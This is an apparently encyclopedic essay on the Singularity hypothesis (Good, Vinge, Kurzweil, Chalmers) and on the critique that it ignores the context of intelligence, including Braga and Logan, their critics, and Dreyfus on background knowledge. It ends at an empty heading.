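# The objection that the Singularity hypothesis ignores the context of intelligence

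## What does the Singularity hypothesis claim?

The Singularity hypothesis is the claim that machine intelligence will rise far above the human level within a short time and transform human life. The name comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity outgrows every finite limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster technical progress and "some essential singularity in the history of the race".

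Some critics argue that intelligence works only in a context: a body, shared know-how, tools, institutions, problems to work on and feedback from the world. They say that forecasts based on faster computers or self-improving programs leave this context out. The strength of this context critique depends on the version of the hypothesis. The versions differ in what they predict, and even more in the evidence they rest on.

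### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The oldest version is the statistician I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could set a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. The classic statement is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, takes its central passage as the basic argument. The passage defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the first one would be the last invention that people need to make.

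The loop in this argument is now called recursive self-improvement. An AI system helps to build a better AI system, which in turn helps to build a better one. Each system only has to contribute to its successor and need not rewrite its own code.

An earlier essay, Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), describes some of the steps. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, and one at the level of the baby Newton only a little more than that. People would next educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good's account thus included education from the start, and he expected it to resemble the training of a baby, by demonstration and by positive and negative reinforcement,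 with talking added later. An editor's note at the end of the essay comes close to the context critique, suggesting that human scientists might keep an advantage in some very difficult fields because they get clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

Good declined to guess the principles on which later machines would run, since ultraintelligent machines would design them. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made this ignorance central to the idea. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) describes the Singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded". Vinge had first noticed this problem among science fiction writers, whose careful extrapolations kept running into an "opaque wall across the future". He thought any greater-than-human intelligence would cause the Singularity, and he listed four ways to get one: computers that wake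 up, large networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge bases his expectation of great speed on an analogy. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, and in natural selection "the world acts as its own simulator". Humans can run what-if experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would be to us as we are to animals. The analogy is reasonable but limited, because a simulation can replace trials in the world only to the extent that the simulator already contains the relevant facts. Much of the later dispute is about how far simulation can replace those trials.

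The inventor Ray Kurzweil instead appeals to a supposed law of history. According to *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil 2001), evolutionary processes, in which he includes technology, use the methods produced at one stage to create the next, so progress grows exponentially. Any particular technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. When one technology levels off, another takes over, and the overall curve keeps climbing. Success also attracts money, which makes the rate of growth itself increase. Kurzweil estimated that the twenty-first century would see about twenty thousand years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000.

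Kurzweil does include the environment in this law. He says an evolutionary process draws on two resources: the order it has already built up and the "chaos" of its environment, which for technology means human ingenuity and changing markets. He considers both practically unlimited. A context critic would say that we cannot take the second for granted.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes the Singularity as the nearly vertical part of the curve of technological growth. Growth stays finite, but unenhanced humans would perceive a break in history. He expects humans to merge with machines in the process, so the resulting intelligence would still belong to human civilisation. He dates the Singularity to 2045.

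### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers put Good's reasoning into a form that shows what an opponent has to deny. He begins with definitions. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is far beyond that, say at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

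1. AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

It follows that AI++ will exist before too long. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so "before too long" means roughly within centuries, with an extra century or so allowed. Chalmers thought "within years" would also be a reasonable reading of "soon after", but he wanted a claim that was cautious and still interesting.

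Each line also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Defeaters can be circumstantial, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources, or motivational, as when people or machines do not want to build a successor or actively stop others from building one. Chalmers does not define a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity, because that would make the conclusion nearly empty. He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind.

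He gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will in time be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are probably extendible. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, and neither is brain emulation, since copying a brain more faithfully does not make it more intelligent.

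Chalmers's third premise is Good's loop. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. One system counts as significantly more intelligent than another only if the gap is at least δ. Chalmers claims that every machine in the series will, absent defeaters, create one significantly more intelligent than itself. If AI₀ has intelligence I₀, the nth machine has at least I₀ + nδ, which exceeds any given level after enough generations. He also allows δ to be a ratio. If each machine were 10 percent more intelligent than its maker, 49 generations would give a hundredfold increase.

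The fixed minimum is essential. Suppose that the first gain is 10 percent, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine is still better than the one before it, but the gains multiply out to only about 21 percent in all. To rule this out, Chalmers relies on the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls this the most crucial assumption and perhaps the most promising one to attack. In its defence, he argues that a seemingly modest difference in design ability, like that between Turing and an average human, can make the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Turing also had mathematics, colleagues and a university behind him, so the example also suggests that context matters.

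Chalmers gives a version of the argument that doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence, which an opponent might deny exists. It requires some capacity G, such as programming ability, that grows in step with the ability to create systems with more of it. It also requires a capacity H that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, that rises when G rises far enough. If G explodes, H explodes too. The argument then depends on the link between G and H, and Chalmers grants that how closely such capacities are correlated is an open question. Programming ability might explode while the ability to solve scientific or social problems lagged behind.

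A brilliant machine might be unable to build a better successor because it lacks laboratories, data or chips. If we call this lack a defeater, Chalmers's conclusion stands, because it only applies when there are no defeaters. If we say instead that the machine never had the capacity to build a better successor, the proportionality thesis is false. Chalmers remarks in a footnote that the line between defeaters and missing capacities is blurry, and that resource limits might fall on either side. He thinks this will not matter much for his purposes, but it matters a great deal for critics who think that capacity depends on surroundings.

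### Where computing power comes in

Kurzweil's case relies mainly on the growth of computing power. His 2001 essay plots the computing speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. That figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. He estimates that a brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. Extending the curve, he expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing power around 2023, and as much as all human brains together by about 2049. At one doubling a year, an error in the brain estimate by a factor of a thousand would move these dates by only ten years.

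A simple model underlies the curve. Computing power V is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and W grows at a rate proportional to V, so both grow exponentially. If the model also includes rising spending on computing, the growth rate itself increases. The model has no separate terms for other limits on the growth of knowledge, such as experiments that take a fixed time or a shortage of skilled people.

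Kurzweil calls computing hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for intelligence and says that the software matters even more. He expects to get the software mainly by reverse engineering the brain, and he expects this to succeed on schedule because the resolution of brain scanning is, by his 2005 account, doubling every year. His software forecast, like his hardware forecast, therefore relies on extrapolating a trend.

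Vinge uses progress in hardware mainly to support his predicted date for the Singularity. Three of his four routes to greater-than-human intelligence depend in large part on better computers, and he said, "based largely on this trend," that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. If the Singularity failed to happen, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of design. His account of what happens after greater-than-human intelligence arrives depends less on raw speed. He asks whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight, and he plainly doubts it. If the hardware trend ended, his dates would lose their support, but his claim that we cannot foresee what follows a greater intelligence would not be affected.

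Good treats computing power as one input among several. In his 1962 essay, he attributes faster progress to better computers and better programming techniques, "especially the latter", and uses component speed mainly to estimate what a machine with as many parts as the brain would cost. Chalmers goes further and rejects extrapolating from hardware to predict when AI will come, because he thinks software is the biggest bottleneck. In 2010, he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

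Chalmers returns to hardware later in his argument, because the induction over generations shows only that AI++ will come eventually. To show that it will come soon, he assumes that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than brains, so that each step takes less time than the step from humans to AI+ did. He also describes a separate "speed explosion", an idea that goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. If computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are computers, the next doubling takes two years, the following one takes one year, then six months, then three months, and so on, for a total that converges on four years.

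The sum has a limit only if all of the work on each generation speeds up. If each generation also needs six months in a chip factory, and the factory does not get faster, the waiting times never fall below six months and the limit point disappears. There would still be a doubling about every six months, which is extremely fast. A bottleneck of this kind would therefore refute the strictest form of the Singularity hypothesis but remain compatible with much of the looser form.

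### How fast, and has it begun?

A fast take-off is a passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI in months or a few years rather than decades. Versions of the Singularity hypothesis differ on fast take-off, though people often treat it as part of the hypothesis. Vinge wondered what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first awakening. Chalmers's stated conclusion would still hold if the take-off lasted several decades. Kurzweil describes progress that accelerates without a sudden break.

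The difference helps in interpreting some announcements from 2026. In July Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", but added that the transition was still part of "one crazy exponential" curve with no decisive tipping point. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, also said in July that the Singularity had arrived. In August Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, said that the world had entered it on January 1, 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, has placed the world only in "the foothills of the singularity".

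Altman's remark fits Kurzweil's picture much better than Vinge's, because it describes a single continuous curve, not a wall across the future. The claim that the Singularity has begun is also weaker than the claim that AI++ exists. The best support for the weaker claim is that AI now does a visible share of the work of building AI. Anthropic's model Claude did most or all of the work in about 1 percent of the steps of developing its successor in March 2026, and in more than 25 percent by November. This is recursive self-improvement in the plain sense of the term, but its effect on the pace of development depends on the remaining steps. If all the steps took equally long and had to be done one after another, a machine that did a quarter of them instantly would shorten the cycle by a quarter.

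## What do critics mean when they say the hypothesis ignores context?

The most explicit version of the context critique comes from Adriana Braga, who studies communication in Rio de Janeiro, and Robert Logan, a Toronto physicist who once worked with the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. In *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes*, Braga and Logan (2017) argue that no computer will ever be more intelligent than its human creators. They think Singularity advocates believe otherwise because those advocates treat artificial intelligence as "a figure without a ground". Braga and Logan also edited the special issue of the journal *Information* that the paper led, and invited other scholars to support or criticise the paper.

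The critics make several claims, some much stronger than others. One is that forecasts based on computing power leave out something important, which could be true even if most of the paper is wrong.

### Figure and ground

McLuhan took the terms "figure" and "ground" from Gestalt psychology. The figure is whatever someone attends to in a situation, and the ground is the much larger part they don't notice. His example, which Kuhns includes in *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations*, is a lecture. While a listener follows the speaker's words, the words are the figure, and the hum of the lights, the noise from the street and the feel of the chair are part of the ground. If the chair gets uncomfortable, it becomes the figure and the words become part of the ground.

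What a thing can do also depends on its ground. In a 1970 lecture that Kuhns quotes, McLuhan said that the medium is not the motorcar but "the highway, the factories, and the oil companies". The same car takes nobody anywhere in a country with no roads or petrol. Anyone who predicted journey times from engine power alone would get them badly wrong.

Braga and Logan's own examples are about how a figure's meaning changes when its ground changes, even though the figure stays the same. A smoking factory chimney once stood for industrial progress and now stands for pollution. A suntan was once a sign that someone worked in the fields and later became a sign that they could afford holidays.

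In AI, these critics treat logic and computation as the figure. They rely on McLuhan's remark, which Kuhns dates to 1978, that logic is figure without a ground. The ground consists of human traits such as purpose, goals, curiosity, imagination, intuition, emotions, desires, pleasure, a sense of beauty, values, experience, wisdom, judgment and humour. Without these, they say, only logic is left of intelligence.

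In McLuhan's examples, most of the ground lies around the figure, in roads, factories and street noise. Braga and Logan put most of it inside the person, though they sometimes include outside circumstances, as when they say that a computer works on a problem with no idea of the context in which it arose. The metaphor makes lacking an emotion and lacking a laboratory look like similar obstacles, but they are very different.

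### The missing self

An idea from Terrence Deacon, an anthropologist whose book *Incomplete Nature* is about how minds could have emerged from matter, ties the list together. Braga and Logan take from him the claim that nothing can be sentient or intelligent without a sense of self, and his definition of information as "about something for something toward some end". A thermometer reading of 39 degrees is information in this sense for a parent, because it is about a child's fever and helps the parent decide whether to call a doctor, but it is not information for the thermometer. Braga and Logan say that a computer likewise has only Shannon information, the engineer's measure of how much signal a channel carries, which means nothing to the computer.

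Braga and Logan then argue that a computer has no self, so it has no purposes of its own. It has no body chemistry, pleasure or pain, so it has no emotions. Curiosity is partly an emotion, so the computer cannot be curious. Values depend on purposes, so it has no values, and it cannot become wise because wisdom comes from emotional experiences. Imagination requires images, which computers lack because they do not see or feel. In Braga and Logan's view, logic cannot make up for these missing abilities because it only shows that one set of statements is equivalent to another.

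Braga and Logan consider the reply that people could program the missing traits in. They answer that programmed curiosity would be the programmers' curiosity and so could not exceed human curiosity, and they say much the same about values and decisions. This argument is weak, and their own paper contains a counterexample. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played the board game Go against itself for three days and then won all 100 of its games against the program that had beaten a human champion. Its programmers could not play Go at anything like that level, but they had built a procedure that found moves they could not have found. Braga and Logan call this perhaps the biggest challenge to their scepticism, and answer that games have fixed rules while life does not. That may explain why Go is easier than science, but AlphaGo Zero still contradicts the principle that a program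 cannot exceed its programmers.

The paper also makes large concessions. Braga and Logan grant that they arrived at their list subjectively, and that they may be defining a humane form of intelligence. They compare human and machine intelligence to apples and oranges, and say it makes no sense to call either one greater. They also accept a reviewer's point that a technological singularity without any attempt to duplicate human intelligence is "altogether possible", though outside their subject. Good's argument requires a machine that designs better machines, not a copy of a human mind, and Chalmers's doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. Much of the Singularity hypothesis could therefore be true even if the paper's official conclusion is right.

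### Four claims in one charge

It helps to split the charge into four claims:

1. Dependence: intelligence needs a background.
2. Lack: today's machines do not have this background.
3. Impossibility: machines can never have it.
4. Forecasting: predictions of machine intelligence from growing computing power therefore fail.

The dependence claim is the easiest to accept. It doesn't imply the lack claim, because a machine might already have the background, or enough of it. Whether it does is a factual question, and the answer can change from year to year. Together, the two claims imply that today's machines fall short, but not that later ones will.

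To justify their "never", Braga and Logan must show that human intelligence is impossible for computers, but they often argue from what the computers of their time lacked. *Can Computers Become Conscious* (Logan, 2017), a companion paper in the same issue, shows how easily the two claims can be confused. Its abstract says that computers could never reach human intelligence, then adds "at least, at the current level" of computer technology, which limits the claim to what computers lacked at the time.

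If the dependence and impossibility claims are both true, the forecasting claim follows, because no amount of computing power could produce an intelligent machine. But the forecasting claim can be true even if the impossibility claim is false. It also follows from the dependence claim and the premise that the background does not grow along with computing power.

Suppose a field of research needs both computing and experiments, and its output is proportional to whichever is scarcer. Computing doubles every year, and the number of experiments doubles every ten years. If the two start in balance, after ten years computing has grown 1,024-fold but output has only doubled. The machines in this example can use experiments as well as any human scientist, so they lack no ability in principle, but a forecast that output would grow with computing is still too high by a factor of 512. The example is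 extreme because it assumes that more computing can't make up for a lack of experiments. If better computing lets researchers manage with fewer experiments, the error shrinks.

The further premise can also be false. A machine may need to acquire a background only once, after which its owners can copy that background to a million other machines at little cost. Intelligence would then depend on a background, but the forecast might still be right.

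Braga and Logan quote the writer Sam Harris, who suggested that a superintelligent machine could do 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week, about a million times human speed. They answer in one sentence that scientific work requires observations, and instruments that someone has to design and build. This is the better argument, because it bears more directly on a fast take-off than anything they say about humour or beauty, and it holds whether or not the machine has a self.

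Other critics make forecasts without claiming that machine intelligence is impossible. Mitchell (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, argued that AI systems lacked a humanlike grasp of situations, citing studies in which deep-learning systems were fragile. She thought deeper networks and larger datasets alone were unlikely to fix this, and called for a return to AI's roots as an interdisciplinary science of intelligence. Later systems can prove her wrong about which approach will work, whereas a claim about what machines can never do is much harder to test.

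If the forecasting claim is sound, it counts against Kurzweil's and Vinge's dates, but it doesn't refute Good's loop unless the missing background also hinders the design of new machines.

### Ability and experience

Braga and Logan say that human intelligence has a subjective side, not purely rational, that a computer can never duplicate. This could mean that a computer will never do certain things, or that it will never feel what people feel when doing them. Bruiger (2018) points out in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?* that the word "mind" covers both the behaviour a system produces and the experience people know from the inside.

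Many arguments conclude that machines will lack an ability because they lack conscious experience, without showing that the ability requires experience. *The myth of artificial intelligence and why it persists* (2023), a post on the philosophy blog Against Professional Philosophy, makes this inference unusually explicit. It starts from John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols. By Searle's argument, a computer that passes the Turing test, so that a questioner cannot tell its written answers from a person's, still has no consciousness. The post adds that all human thinking, including its rational achievements, is conscious, and concludes that no computer can equal those achievements, even in principle.

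Even if people are always conscious when they find a proof, it does not follow that only a conscious being can find one. We could define "equal achievement" so that a proof counts only if its author understood it consciously, but mathematicians could still use the machine's proof, and engineers could still build the chip that the machine designed. A Singularity of unconscious machines would be strange and perhaps bleak, but it would change the world about as much as a Singularity of conscious ones.

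Braga and Logan also have a better argument, in which experience does affect ability. They cite a patient with damage to part of the frontal lobe who had lost all emotion and could no longer make decisions, although his knowledge was intact. If an agent needs feelings to choose, a machine without them couldn't make decisions. The case is evidence about human brains, but the damage removed both the felt emotion and the signals the brain uses to rank its options. We can't tell from it which of the two the patient needed to make decisions, and a machine such as AlphaGo Zero can rank its options without dopamine.

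Critics also make claims about ability that people can test. Personal questions such as "Have you ever been in love?" were supposed to expose a computer easily in a Turing test. Language models now answer such questions fluently, which doesn't mean that they have been in love. Miroshnichenko (2018), in *AI to Bypass Creativity*, reported something similar about journalism, which many people thought too creative for machines. One news-writing program produced 1.5 billion stories in 2016, and in some studies readers could not tell machine-written news from news written by people. News reports are a fairly easy case because much of the work is routine, but writing them turned out not to require the inner life that people associate with it.

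The subjective claim is strongest where experience is what people want. Someone in grief may want a friend who has also lost a parent, and a machine will not be that friend even if it says all the right things. Braga and Logan say they wrote the paper partly out of fear that people would lower the standard for intelligence until machines could meet it, and would come to value imagination, altruism and wisdom less. That is a reasonable worry about what people will value, but it gives little reason to expect that machines will stay below any given level of ability.

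### The replies

There are few direct replies. Most of the nineteen pieces in the special issue are about other subjects, such as misinformation about superintelligence or a test in which robots invent team sports. Detailed answers since then seem to be even rarer, although the paper has 84 citations by the journal's count.

Wang, Liu and Dougherty (2018) give the fullest answer in *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*. They agree that a general AI needs all the traits on the list and that the mainstream techniques of the time could not produce them, but they deny that producing them is impossible. They call Braga and Logan's idea of intelligence anthropocentric. People say that fish and birds have vision although they see very differently from us, and Wang, Liu and Dougherty want to use "emotion" and "curiosity" in the same way, defining them by function rather than biology.

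Their evidence is NARS, a reasoning program that has to work with too little knowledge and too little computing time. For each statement it handles, NARS stores one value for how true the statement is and another for how far its goals require it to be true. The closer the two values are, the higher the program's "satisfaction", and a running total serves as a kind of mood. NARS gives more processing to matters with strong positive or negative values, and devotes more resources to new tasks when its mood is good. It also derives new goals from old ones, and a derived goal can become stronger than the original and even suppress it. The designers therefore cannot fix in advance which goals the program will end up with, which answers the objection that a computer only has its programmers' values.

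This shows that a machine can carry out some of the functions of emotion, but not that it does so as well as people do, and Wang and his co-authors describe the results as preliminary. They had not yet built anything for imagination, aesthetics or humour. Their doubts about mainstream methods have also held up poorly, because large language models were later developed from those methods.

They also reject the Singularity, for their own reasons. They distinguish how well a system solves problems from how fast that ability grows, and use "intelligence" to mean only the rate of growth. They expect a general AI to improve without limit but at a steady rate, and see no evidence for a machine whose ability and rate of learning both grow exponentially. A steadily improving AI could still become far better than people at most problems, but it would take longer than a fast take-off allows.

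Potapov (2018), who accepts the Singularity hypothesis, replies in *Technological Singularity* that the Singularity does not depend on strong AI, meaning a machine with all the qualities of a human mind. He predicts another in a series of transitions in which a new level of control arises above the existing ones, as nervous systems once did and culture did later. Criticism based on consciousness mostly doesn't apply to a machine that only has general abilities. He admits that progress has been smallest in areas like humour and emotional intelligence, but uneven progress still counts. This is a good answer to the argument from the missing self but a poor one to the forecasting claim, because Potapov takes his timing from the same kind of growth curves as Kurzweil and doesn't ask whether some slower input could hold back that growth.

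Landgrebe and Smith defend "never" differently in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a form that runs on a computer. This argument is about ability, so it avoids the unsupported step from experience to performance. But it depends on assuming that a machine must model the brain to match what the brain does, which is doubtful given that aircraft fly without modelling birds.

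### Kinds of background

The word "context" is too broad to settle much by itself. Arguments in the rest of the debate rely on at least five kinds of background, and a team developing a new drug would need all of them at once.

Bodily context includes senses, hands and, on some accounts, needs and feelings. Lunceford (2018), in *Love, Emotion and the Singularity*, concludes that anything that transcends human cognition must have a partly biological body. Bruiger's requirement is stricter, since he thinks embodiment is a history of interaction with an environment, shaped by natural selection, and that nobody can supply it by attaching sensors to a program. The drug team needs only someone or something to handle the samples.

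Tacit background is know-how that a person cannot fully put into words. An experienced chemist may see that a reaction is going wrong before she can say why. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom Braga and Logan cite as a forerunner, based his case against AI on this kind of knowledge.

Cultural background is what earlier people worked out and passed on, such as language, mathematics and textbooks. The AI researcher François Chollet argues that most of our intelligence resides there rather than in individual brains. Indian mathematicians, for example, marked an empty column of the abacus with a dot, and the dot became zero. Braga and Logan use this example to argue that creativity defies logic, but it also illustrates Chollet's point, because everyone who later learned the notation could do sums that had once been hard, without being any cleverer.

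Institutions supply money, laboratories, a division of labour, and permission to act. The drug team, for example, cannot test anything on patients until a regulator agrees. Computers can also be part of this background. In *Landscapes*, Rushkoff (2015) suggests that people should see digital technology as a landscape rather than a thinking subject, and Braga and Logan end their paper by hoping that networks will make human groups more intelligent. This resembles one of Vinge's own routes to the Singularity, in which large networks "wake up" together with their users.

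Evidential background consists of observations and feedback from the world, which the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen thinks no AI could do without. Logan and Braga (2020), in *AI and the Singularity*, the book version of the special issue, describe how astronomers nearly missed the first collision of two neutron stars detected through gravitational waves. One detector registered a signal, but software had discarded the matching signal at a second detector because of a glitch there. A scientist found it by checking the data by hand, and a satellite had recorded a burst of gamma rays two seconds after the wave. Logan and Braga infer that AI will never entirely replace human intelligence, which is far too much to conclude from one fault in one program. The story is better evidence that a discovery can depend on a second instrument and a satellite that happened to record the same event.

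These kinds of background put very different limits on speed. Once one machine has learned chemistry from the textbooks, its owners can copy it in minutes. A regulator can change its rules, but only if people agree. If the drug team needs to know how patients are doing after five years, it has to wait five years, however fast its computers are.

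## Can a machine acquire the background knowledge that people take for granted?

Textbooks leave out most of what their readers already know. A chemistry book doesn't mention that spilled acid runs downhill, or that a colleague who says "well done" when someone breaks a flask is being sarcastic. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued for over forty years that computers could not pick up this unstated background in the way AI researchers expected. If he was right, a machine could read a whole library and still lack the background knowledge it needs to use what it had read.

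### Why rules run out

Dreyfus's main target was symbolic AI, in which a program applies explicit rules to explicit facts. Marvin Minsky, who headed MIT's AI laboratory, guessed that a machine would need about a hundred thousand items of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million, well organised, should be enough for a very great intelligence. He invited readers who doubted this to multiply by ten. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, thought a longer list would not help, because the program would still have to work out which facts mattered at a given moment.

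One of his examples comes from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who used it to argue that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable. The sentence to translate is "The box was in the pen," which describes where a boy found his toy box. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator usually has to choose between them. People choose the enclosure at once because they know toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens.

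A program could work out that "pen" means a playpen in "The box was in the pen" by using a table of sizes and a rule that a large thing cannot be inside a smaller one. Minsky proposed something of this kind. But if someone whispers the sentence in a James Bond film, the box may be a tiny gadget and the pen a fountain pen, so the program needs another rule for when the size rule applies. It might assume ordinary sizes except in spy stories, but then it has to recognise a spy story, perhaps by the whispering. People also whisper when a baby is asleep in the playpen, so the program needs yet another rule for when whispering is a sign of conspiracy. It also has to ignore the day of the week and the number of insects in the room, although either could matter in some stories.

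The regress would stop if some features meant the same thing in every situation, but Dreyfus thought nobody had found any. It would also stop at a context so broad that nobody needs to recognise it. Dreyfus believed that people have such a context, the human way of life, because they live it, not because they store a description of it.

On Dreyfus's account, background knowledge depends on goals, bodies and culture. Recognising a chair means understanding how it fits into the lives of creatures that have a certain shape, get tired and keep furniture. In the third edition of his book, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) adds an example from the anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu. In a society where gifts matter, someone who receives one must wait before giving one in return, and must choose something different, because handing back an identical object straight away amounts to a refusal.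 Members of the society get this right without consulting a rule. Their know-how, a trained readiness to respond, directs their attention before any reasoning starts, just as a janitor notices the dust in a room when most other people don't.

Philosophers usually discuss this difficulty as the frame problem. The AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes first raised it as a technical problem about action. When a robot moves a cup, it has to update the cup's position and leave nearly everything else as it was, and nobody can write a rule for every fact that stays the same. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) recounts that the philosopher Daniel Dennett turned this into a wider problem about how people select what to consider. In Dennett's story, a robot has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. It pulls out the wagon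 that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers then build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions. This robot proves that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and soon afterwards the bomb goes off. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) defines the frame problem in the wider sense, as the difficulty of explaining how a non-magical system can be sensitive to what is relevant in a context.

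The regress argument held up well against attempts to write down common sense by hand. In the 1980s the AI researcher Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a ten-year project to write down the millions of things that everyone assumes everyone else knows, and he gave it a 60 percent chance of success. According to *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* (1998), a set of class notes, his attempt to write explicit rules of relevance failed after more than a thousand rules. In the notes' example, a jockey's past record is what matters in a race unless the jockey has an allergy and there is goldenrod at the track.

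The argument is weaker against computers in general. Anything that follows rules, including a person, must at some level just respond, and Dreyfus accepted that computers do this too when they react to the holes in a punched card or the dots of a television image. He doubted that fixed reactions to such simple inputs could add up to human flexibility, but he admitted that a full refutation would have to show that the world cannot be analysed into inputs of this kind. His case for this again relies on the regress, which assumes that a machine must recognise each context by looking up what its features mean.

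### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus also explained why AI researchers stayed optimistic. Around 1970, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU could obey commands in simple English about a simulated world of toy blocks. In such a small world the programmers could decide beforehand which features might matter, so the problem of relevance never came up. Researchers hoped to enlarge these worlds until they covered everyday life, but they failed. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, reports that Bar-Hillel called this kind of thinking the first-step fallacy. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, then at the RAND Corporation, joked that by this standard the first monkey up a tree had made progress towards a moon flight. According to a review of Dreyfus's book in The New York Review of Books, researchers with such hopes assumed that getting from the simple to the complex only takes more of the same.

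In 2012 Dreyfus applied the charge to the Singularity. He said that calling something a first step assumes that continuing in the same way will eventually succeed. Early success cannot justify this assumption, because there may be a serious obstacle further on, just as someone who climbs a hill has no assurance of reaching the sky by continuing. Unless we know that the work so far leads to AI, he argued, we aren't entitled to call it incremental progress. He thought that hopes for the Singularity came from a longing to escape death by turning ourselves into information, and he suggested that we face up to our finite, embodied lives instead.

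The remark about motives has no bearing on whether the forecast is true, but the logical point does. Chalmers's argument needs an extendible method, and the first-step fallacy is to assume that a method is extendible because it has worked so far. Kurzweil's curves are open to a similar objection, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet him that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. Pointing out the fallacy removes a reason for optimism but doesn't give us a reason to expect an obstacle. The first liquid-fuelled rocket, in 1926, rose about twelve metres, which is lower than many monkeys climb, yet it was a step towards the moon. We can tell whether a method is extendible only by looking at how it works.

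### Papert's memo and a later assessment

Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, wrote an early and furious reply to Dreyfus's first papers, before Dreyfus's book appeared. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Papert complained that whenever one algorithm failed, Dreyfus concluded that no algorithm could work. For example, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry, and he drew conclusions about all possible digital computers from the time this takes. Papert also accused him of ignoring size. A task beyond the computers of the first decade might be manageable for one with a million times their capacity, but Papert said Dreyfus's theory of computation had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Papert thought that even a proof that machines have some limit would mean little for research unless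 it showed where the limit was. Dreyfus got into most trouble when he tried to be specific, and a chess program beat him while one of his papers was in press.

Papert was right about size, but neural networks, the method he had opposed, later gained most from bigger machines. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus's 1988 article *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, he and Minsky had attacked neural networks so effectively that by 1970 only a few poorly funded efforts remained.

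Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, assessed Dreyfus's 1965 report for RAND as a set of forecasts and found it remarkably prescient. Dreyfus had predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, had noticed that early successes in AI kept leading to lofty claims and then to unexpected difficulties, and had understood why ambiguous language would be hard for computers. People had good reason to doubt him in 1965, because he was an outsider contradicting the experts, but he did better than they did.

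Armstrong and colleagues think Dreyfus erred by pushing his predictions to extremes. He suggested that computers might be near the limit of what they could do, and that researchers could do nothing directly towards building intelligent machines. He didn't foresee that researchers would find new methods to get round the problems he had identified. By 2014, computers could beat every human at chess and had won at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where the clues are full of ambiguity. Dreyfus was right about what one method lacked, but he drew a conclusion about digital computers in general. Much the same mistake weakens Braga and Logan's case.

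### When nobody writes the rules

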